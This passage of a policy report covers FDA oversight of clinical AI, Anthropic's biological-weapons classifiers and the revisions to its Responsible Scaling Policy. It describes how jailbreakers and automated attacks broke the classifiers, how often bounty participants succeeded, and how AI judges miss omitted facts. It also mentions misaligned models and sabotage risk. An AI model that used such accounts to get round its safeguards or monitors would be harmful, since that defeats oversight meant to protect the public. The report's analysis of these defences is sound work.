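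Lenz (2026) also warns in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a generative device's performance may drift even when nobody makes a distinct change. Current quality rules call for renewed testing after release when a manufacturer changes the design, so drift alone might not trigger a test.

The FDA has received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper offering conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects formal policy could take several months or years.

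### Monitoring devices in use

Because no plan can foresee everything, regulators also need to know how devices perform after release, and the same is true for ordinary AI devices. According to Medical Device Network, FDA has acknowledged that manufacturers test many of these mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing clinical conditions. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring plans to detect such shifts in the data.

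FDA's existing surveillance relies on MAUDE, a database of adverse event reports, which can miss the diagnostic errors that matter most. If software overlooks a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and perhaps nobody will connect the delay with the software. In its guidance on change control plans, FDA asks manufacturers to consider how they will track diagnostic errors that do not qualify as adverse events, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version of the software. FDA does not expect every question to apply to every device.

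Monitoring generative devices is harder because they produce so much text. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Clinicians cannot check all of them, so developers also use AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output. The paper cites a study in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. The missing fact might be an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

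A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. In an example that Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed, a judge agrees with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones. They recommend that clinicians check a random sample of the notes the judge passed, without seeing its verdict.

If a team uses a judge to score prompts and keeps whichever scores highest, it may favour errors that the judge overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence, as measured by a judge, by 24.7 points but also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They want independent assessors to compare each changed system with the version it would replace, using cases not used in development. They also want developers to set conditions in advance for undoing an update, even if the judge's scores have improved.

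In the discussion paper, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of samples and checks for declining performance. Lenz observes that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Such a trade would protect patients only if someone had a duty to monitor the devices and a regulator had the power to act on the results. FDA is still asking how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals, and it has left open whether it would need new legal powers.

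## Anthropic's biological-weapons filters: testing and replacing a technical control

Some AI developers already accept less certainty about their misuse filters before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, the same trade-off that FDA is considering for medical devices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, releases a model behind a filter that it expects people to break, pays them to report how they did it, and then repairs or replaces the filter. It has done this since May 2025 with the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological or chemical weapon. No regulator sets the standard the filters must meet, and most of the published figures come from Anthropic's own staff.

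### How Anthropic trains the filters

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get round this with a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore added two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier checks the answer while the model is still producing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the training:

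1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, one rule blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals and another allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for every category, harmful and harmless.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks.
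4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and train a language model to tell harmful content from harmless.

If a new danger comes up, staff can add a rule and generate fresh training data, without waiting to collect real examples of misuse.

The output classifier works token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. After each one it estimates the probability p that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the filter acts on the highest estimate so far:

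score after token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

If Anthropic sets the cut-off at 0.5 and the first three estimates are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.65, the filter stops the answer at the third token. A lower cut-off would catch more help with weapons but also block more help with biology homework, so someone has to decide how many refusals of harmless requests to accept.

### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3 early

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to levels of capability. Until May 2025 every Claude model ran under ASL-2, which meant training models to refuse harmful requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defences against more sophisticated attackers, though not against states. A model needs ASL-3 safeguards once it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain,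 produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this when it released the model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had warned that the next one might require it. The company's policy calls for the stronger safeguards even when Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure it needs. Anthropic wanted practice running the safeguards before they became essential, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

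Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 could help someone make biological weapons. Acting without waiting for proof of danger removes most of the detection time from the delay in adding safeguards. If Opus 4 was the first Claude model with this ability, the safeguards were in place on the day it was released. The drawback is that biology users have to put up with the filters even if the filters were never needed.

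Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. The ASL-3 safeguards therefore focus on preventing universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to most questions in a field, and do not try to block every isolated fact. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards offer less protection if a little guidance turns out to be enough.

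The filters are also useless if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filters. ASL-3 therefore came with more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed.

### The 2025 experiments

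Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They estimate that 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One appeared to at first, but the researchers traced its apparent success to an error in the software around the classifier.

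The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocked everything would have passed the red-teaming test, so the prototype's result is little evidence of how well a filter usable in practice would resist attacks.

The researchers then built a more practical version, with many more categories of harmless content, smaller classifiers and new cut-offs. They ran automated tests using disguised chemical-weapons questions, many of which used jailbreaks absent from the training data. The model blocked 95 percent of the attacks with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, though Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the computing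 needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

People did better than the automated attacks. Anthropic let the public try to get past a chemical-weapons filter on eight questions. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first question, four got answers to all eight. They took 50 hours on average, and each took at least 33. The jailbroken answers usually had less detail than an unguarded model would give, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

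Neither contest tested the filter that Anthropic released with Opus 4, which used smaller classifiers and was designed to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that this filter might be easier to break. In automated tests, the release candidate blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attacks built from 25 biology questions and known jailbreaks. These tests did not cover new methods like those the four winners of the public challenge had to find.

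### Finding and repairing a weakness

Anthropic expects new jailbreaks, so it needs to learn of them quickly. It pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how good the answers are and how many questions the method works on. For 50 hours of work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.

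After a jailbreak is reported, engineers have a language model write many variations of it, then retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the invited contest, which it split by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one or two hours. Deploying it can take days, and Anthropic gives a range of one to ten days for repairs of this kind. A weakness in the design itself can take weeks or months to fix.

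The retrained classifier also blocked harmless material more often. On one set of difficult biology questions, its false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this, but a company that patches often and never checks its refusals could end up with a refusal rate near the prototype's 44 percent.

The drop to 0.53 percent probably overstates how much retraining helps, because the later attacks came from the same contest as the earlier ones and participants tend to reuse what works. Retraining should help less against kinds of attack that nobody has reported.

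With retraining this fast, most of the delay comes from discovering that the filter has failed. Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast rests on its judgement that jailbreaks are hard to find and that it will notice them quickly. An attacker who finds one and keeps it secret could use it for longer, although Anthropic thinks one person is unlikely to stay far ahead of everyone hunting for the reward.

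The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have also tested the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could use unreleased filters, models with no protection, and the classifiers' scores, which an ordinary attacker never gets. They found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would not have stopped related attacks.

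### The 2026 replacement

This kind of testing led to the successor system. The old output classifier judged an answer without the request, so it could miss harm that was obvious from the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the request and the answer together. It was harder to break but cost 50 percent more to run.

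To bring the cost down, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run, and roughly a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. Relative to running the expensive classifier on everything, the cost is

1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

Since nobody gets a refusal at the first stage, the cheap classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

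In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which needs no separate language model. While Claude produces an answer, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up:

probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

This costs almost nothing, because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. If the score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a second classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two:

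final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, where higher means more likely to be harmful. The final score is 0.65, so the probe's high score outweighs the classifier's low one. The combination did better than either alone on recorded attacks, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted a break as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

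| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

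The lower running cost is the best-supported result. Security probably improved too, but the evidence is weaker than you might expect from 1,736 hours of red-teaming. If the final system were as weak as the old one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The comparison is also imperfect because the classifiers guarded different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

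No participant found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier version either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent, measured over a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background, with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the old design refused only 0.073 percent in the paper's own comparison. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

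Anthropic tightened its biology filter when it launched a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false positives in biology because misuse could be catastrophic and it wanted to make the model available to everyone else. When the filter blocked a request, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic revised the filter in August, and by September it listed the biology filter among those with the lowest false positive rates. Tightening a filter of this kind at launch and loosening it after more work is sensible, since a biologist who is wrongly refused can come back later.

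### The automated red team

The number of hours people need to break a filter is a less useful measure of its strength once software can do the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), an automated attack that took months to develop defeated Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in running costs, and Anthropic has since added countermeasures.

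That same month, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company set a goal of having an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It was moderately confident of succeeding. The bounties could represent attackers with ordinary resources, but Anthropic wanted to prepare for more capable ones, eventually including states with large teams.

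Anthropic compared the automated system's results with the best human submissions to the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The bounties covered eight questions and three generations of classifier, giving 24 comparisons. The system won 23 and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic counted the goal as completed on 6 October and announced the result on 19 October.

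Using the best submission for each pair sets a high bar, since no single participant has to be good at everything. But the 24 pairs are not independent trials, because the same eight questions recur on three related classifiers. Anthropic also chose the test, ran it and judged the outcome. It has promised a fuller account, but the announcement gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell by how much the system won or how much harmful detail it extracted.

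If the result holds up, it could shorten the slowest part of the repair cycle, because Anthropic could attack every new classifier for two days before release instead of waiting months for bounty reports, as it used to. But a better attacker also finds more holes in the classifiers, and other well-funded groups could build something similar. Anthropic removed the goal from its roadmap after completing it, and the goals it listed that day include no new one for red-teaming the filters.

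### Independent tests of safeguards

The best outside evidence on how safeguards have changed is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to break the first model using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

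It does not name the two models, so the increase is not a measurement of Anthropic's classifiers. It attributes the increase to faster repairs and to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers. The institute still eventually got past the safeguards on both models, as it had with every other system it had tested.

Protection was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded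 that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

A later comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four companies' models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost of $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group, but it is a much larger obstacle than spending ten minutes with a public jailbreak.

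### What attack tests cannot measure

Red-teaming gives an upper limit on how hard a filter is to break. If one person breaks it in 30 hours, a more skilled person may need only an afternoon. The clean record of the 2025 prototype and the later success of outside experts against the two-classifier system both show how much the result depends on who is trying. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

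Estimating how much harm the filters have prevented is even harder. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that a year without one doesn't show that the filters worked, and a blocked request doesn't show whether the person could have made a weapon. Anthropic concedes in its 2025 safeguards report that nobody can quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. The company instead asks whether it has put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

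Sharma and colleagues tried to connect the two with a simple model. Their most successful red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a weapon takes 20 steps, and an attacker needs a detailed answer at every step and has a 60 percent chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. They present the model as an illustration, which is appropriate because it treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the others, and an attacker can look up some of the missing answers elsewhere.

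Finally, a filter on Claude does not prevent misuse of models that lack one. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so the hundredfold spread in FAR.AI's costs may matter more than the strength of the best filter. An attacker can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. For these reasons, the UK institute describes strong safeguards on leading models as a way to give governments and others time to prepare before the same abilities become widely available. In December 2025, it cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind.

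## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a rule rewritten before its higher thresholds

Anthropic built its biological-weapons filters to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework published by an AI company, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4, from July 2026, as current.

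The largest change came in version 3.0, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models if their safeguards were not ready. No Claude model had yet reached the thresholds at which that promise would have been hardest to keep. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of those thresholds, which it had redefined in the meantime.

### The original promise and its exception

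In 2023 language models were mostly chat programs, and Anthropic wanted a rule for dangers that did not exist yet but could arrive quickly. It chose if-then commitments tied to its AI Safety Levels. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, as Anthropic hoped to define them once it knew more about the models they would cover.

Safeguards can take longer to build than models, so Anthropic also had to decide what to do if the safeguards were late. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" until it could follow its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

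Anthropic hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. Anthropic already expected that it could not build some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by states. It hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models needed those safeguards.

The first version of the policy already had an exception to this promise. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0 so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that in that case it would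 press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.0 also loosened some testing rules. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests every three months and had finished the latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) lists the late tests among four lapses, along with evaluations that had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. In version 2.2, issued the month it activated ASL-3, it added to the kinds of insider whose theft attempts ASL-3 security does not have to stop.

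Asking whether Anthropic would have had a reason to make a revision without any rivals can help show whether it responds to evidence or to competition. Anthropic would have had a reason to lengthen the testing interval, because rushed tests are a problem even for a company with no competitors. A revision made for such a reason could still be harmful, and several of these early revisions loosened the policy.

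### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also removed the safety levels above ASL-3, arguing that a list of controls for future models was too rigid. Anthropic had previously promised security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It now recommends that level of security for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it if other companies do not. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

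Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them regardless of what its competitors do. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether the company follows its procedures.

The main additions were:

- Risk Reports, every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.
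- A Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated public goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments.
- External review of a Risk Report, which is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research.
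- Commitments that depend on what competitors do.

These last commitments changed what happens when Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, the recommended safeguards are not ready, and it is unsure about its rivals.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| None is close behind | Hold back | Hold back while the lead lasts |
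| All those at the frontier have strong safeguards | Hold back | Hold back until it matches them |
| One is moving ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | May continue |
| It cannot tell | Hold back | May continue |

The old policy was therefore less strict than many people thought, and the new one still requires delay in some cases. The important difference is in the last row. Anthropic needed a reason to go ahead under the old exception, but now it has to wait only if there is strong or clear evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company will often not have enough information to tell which scenario applies, so the last row may well be the usual case.

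Anthropic had found that it could not specify future controls well in advance, so even a company without rivals would have dropped the detailed lists of them, but it would not have dropped the promise to hold back. Anthropic attributes that second change to a "collective action problem": if it stopped and less careful companies continued, it could lose influence while the risk stayed the same or grew.

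### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Mostly neutral |
| 3.2, 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight |
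| 3.3, 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefined the AI research threshold; limited who must see unredacted Risk Reports; required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

The weapons threshold has become easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed it if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

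In version 3.4 Anthropic also narrowed the group of employees who must receive the full Risk Report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It said some material had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a plausible security reason, but the change also leaves fewer people able to object if the public version is misleading. Other employees still get a version with minimal redactions.

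### The AI research threshold, before and after

The AI research threshold concerns systems that speed up AI development, so that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic changed both the threshold and what it must do when a system reaches it.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2, lower threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | Make the case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level |
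| 2.1 and 2.2, higher threshold | A model can dramatically speed up the growth in AI capability | Apply higher safeguards, which Anthropic never clearly defined |
| 3.0 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Carry out security research, internal monitoring, alignment assessments and red-teaming, and report on them with outside review |
| 3.4 | Models can replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | The same as in 3.0 |

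A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic still recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at this threshold, but no longer promises to make one itself. Its Risk Reports may contain much of the same analysis, but Anthropic can also conclude in them that the risk is high and decide to proceed anyway.

Anthropic removed the lower threshold when it was having trouble showing that its models were still below it. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, it replaced both thresholds with one close to the higher of the two. The change removed a requirement that might soon have applied, though the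 timing does not prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the duty, since it was already doing some of the work voluntarily.

In version 3.4 Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give

3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

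Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which developers would have to achieve in one year to double the pace. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily be enough, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment. In an internal survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, according to Quartz (2026). Even if that estimate is right, it does not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

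The comparison is also with the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose progress without AI tools would now have slowed to threefold a year, but the tools keep it at its earlier rate of ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since two years of threefold progress now take one year (3² = 9). But progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that such a trend might continue at the same pace, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

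Outside evaluators soon found that Anthropic was very close to the threshold. The company's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In the example above, that is about a 76-fold increase in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for any existing measurement of AI progress to detect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right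 now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the review, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic answered on 10 November in an amended prospectus for investors. Zinner reports that the company had determined it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because, since version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. Allowing forecasts means the threshold can be met earlier, which is sensible when test results reveal an acceleration only after it has happened. In its Roadmap, Anthropic had thought it plausible that such systems would arrive as soon as early 2027.

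It is less clear what the announcement requires. External review depends on whether Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, but the company based its determination on models that do not exist yet. Some of the safeguards were also unfinished. Anthropic planned to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to check them for threats by 1 January 2027, but its October update did not list that goal as complete. The original policy called for a pause if Anthropic reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In November Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

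### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: test results were too ambiguous, governments had acted too slowly, and one company could not build the highest safeguards alone.

Claude models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

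Yet under the old policy, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases, as it did with ASL-3. Ambiguity does not explain why Anthropic's own duty should become weaker, even if it makes governments and competitors harder to persuade, as Anthropic says. The new AI research threshold is hardly easier to measure. Anthropic has already revised it twice and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize."

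When Anthropic complained about slow government action, it mostly meant the US federal government, where officials had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth. In the same announcement, it counted laws in California, New York and the EU among the policy's successes because they require developers to publish safety frameworks. Those laws do not require rivals to match ASL-4 security, so Anthropic's competitive problem remains. But slow government action does not make a dangerous model safer. If anything, a company's own limits matter more when there are few others. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

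To support its third reason, Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. This supports the claim that a company cannot stop the world's most capable states by itself. But the security standard that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its industry recommendations was roughly SL4, and the quotation does not show that Anthropic could never reach that level alone.

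Anthropic could have complied with the old policy even if it could not build the safeguards, because it could have waited, which a company can do alone. But waiting is expensive and might not reduce the total risk if others continue. Anthropic repeated this argument in June 2026, when it rejected pausing immediately on its own. According to Quartz, it said that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

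The strength of that argument depends on how Anthropic's presence at the frontier affects other companies. If its example and research make them much safer, losing its position could increase the risk. But a pause could reduce the risk, even if nobody joined in, if competition from Anthropic mostly makes everyone go faster. Anthropic has evidence of the first effect, since other companies copied its framework and some built similar filters, but it has not shown that this benefit outweighs the acceleration. It changed the rule because it predicted competitive pressure. When it published version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others rushed ahead, had not yet arisen.

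### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, says the biggest change in the new policy is the move away from an implied commitment to pause. His original core goals for such policies were more about getting companies to build safeguards and agree on the risks, and did not include a large voluntary pause. According to Williams and Freund's summary of his case, he thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely and stresses how much effort even ASL-3 took.

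The defence also includes an argument about incentives. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can force a company to stop, the company has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. The company might judge more honestly if crossing the threshold carried a lighter duty. Anthropic's announcement in November fits this argument, because the company declared the AI research threshold met before any released model had clearly crossed it. But it did so in a prospectus, where securities law gives it a separate reason to disclose risks to investors, so the lighter duty may not explain its candour.

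The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when they made important decisions. The time-inconsistency argument predicts this harm. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to stop if necessary cannot undo that decision, and people may trust its next promise less.

The exception for competitors weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its word, because anyone who read the footnote could see that the commitment was conditional. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct people who took it that way. Anthropic also did not invoke the exception, which would have required it to identify a competitor with weaker safeguards. Instead, it removed the rule in all cases, including those where it does not know what its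 competitors are doing.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down the additional risk from its models. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. Losing the promise concerns them less than it concerns some other critics, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely and partly because the exception had always made the commitment conditional.

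They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk will attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. Other companies could also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like Risk Reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

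They reasonably prefer openness to an empty promise, but they leave out a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept the duty to wait as the default and written a clearer exception, for example one that required the Long-Term Benefit Trust to agree that a competitor was ahead and less careful. The company would then have had to defend each decision to proceed, with evidence, to someone outside management. Version 3.4 comes close to this in one case, by requiring the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

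### What the Risk Reports have revealed

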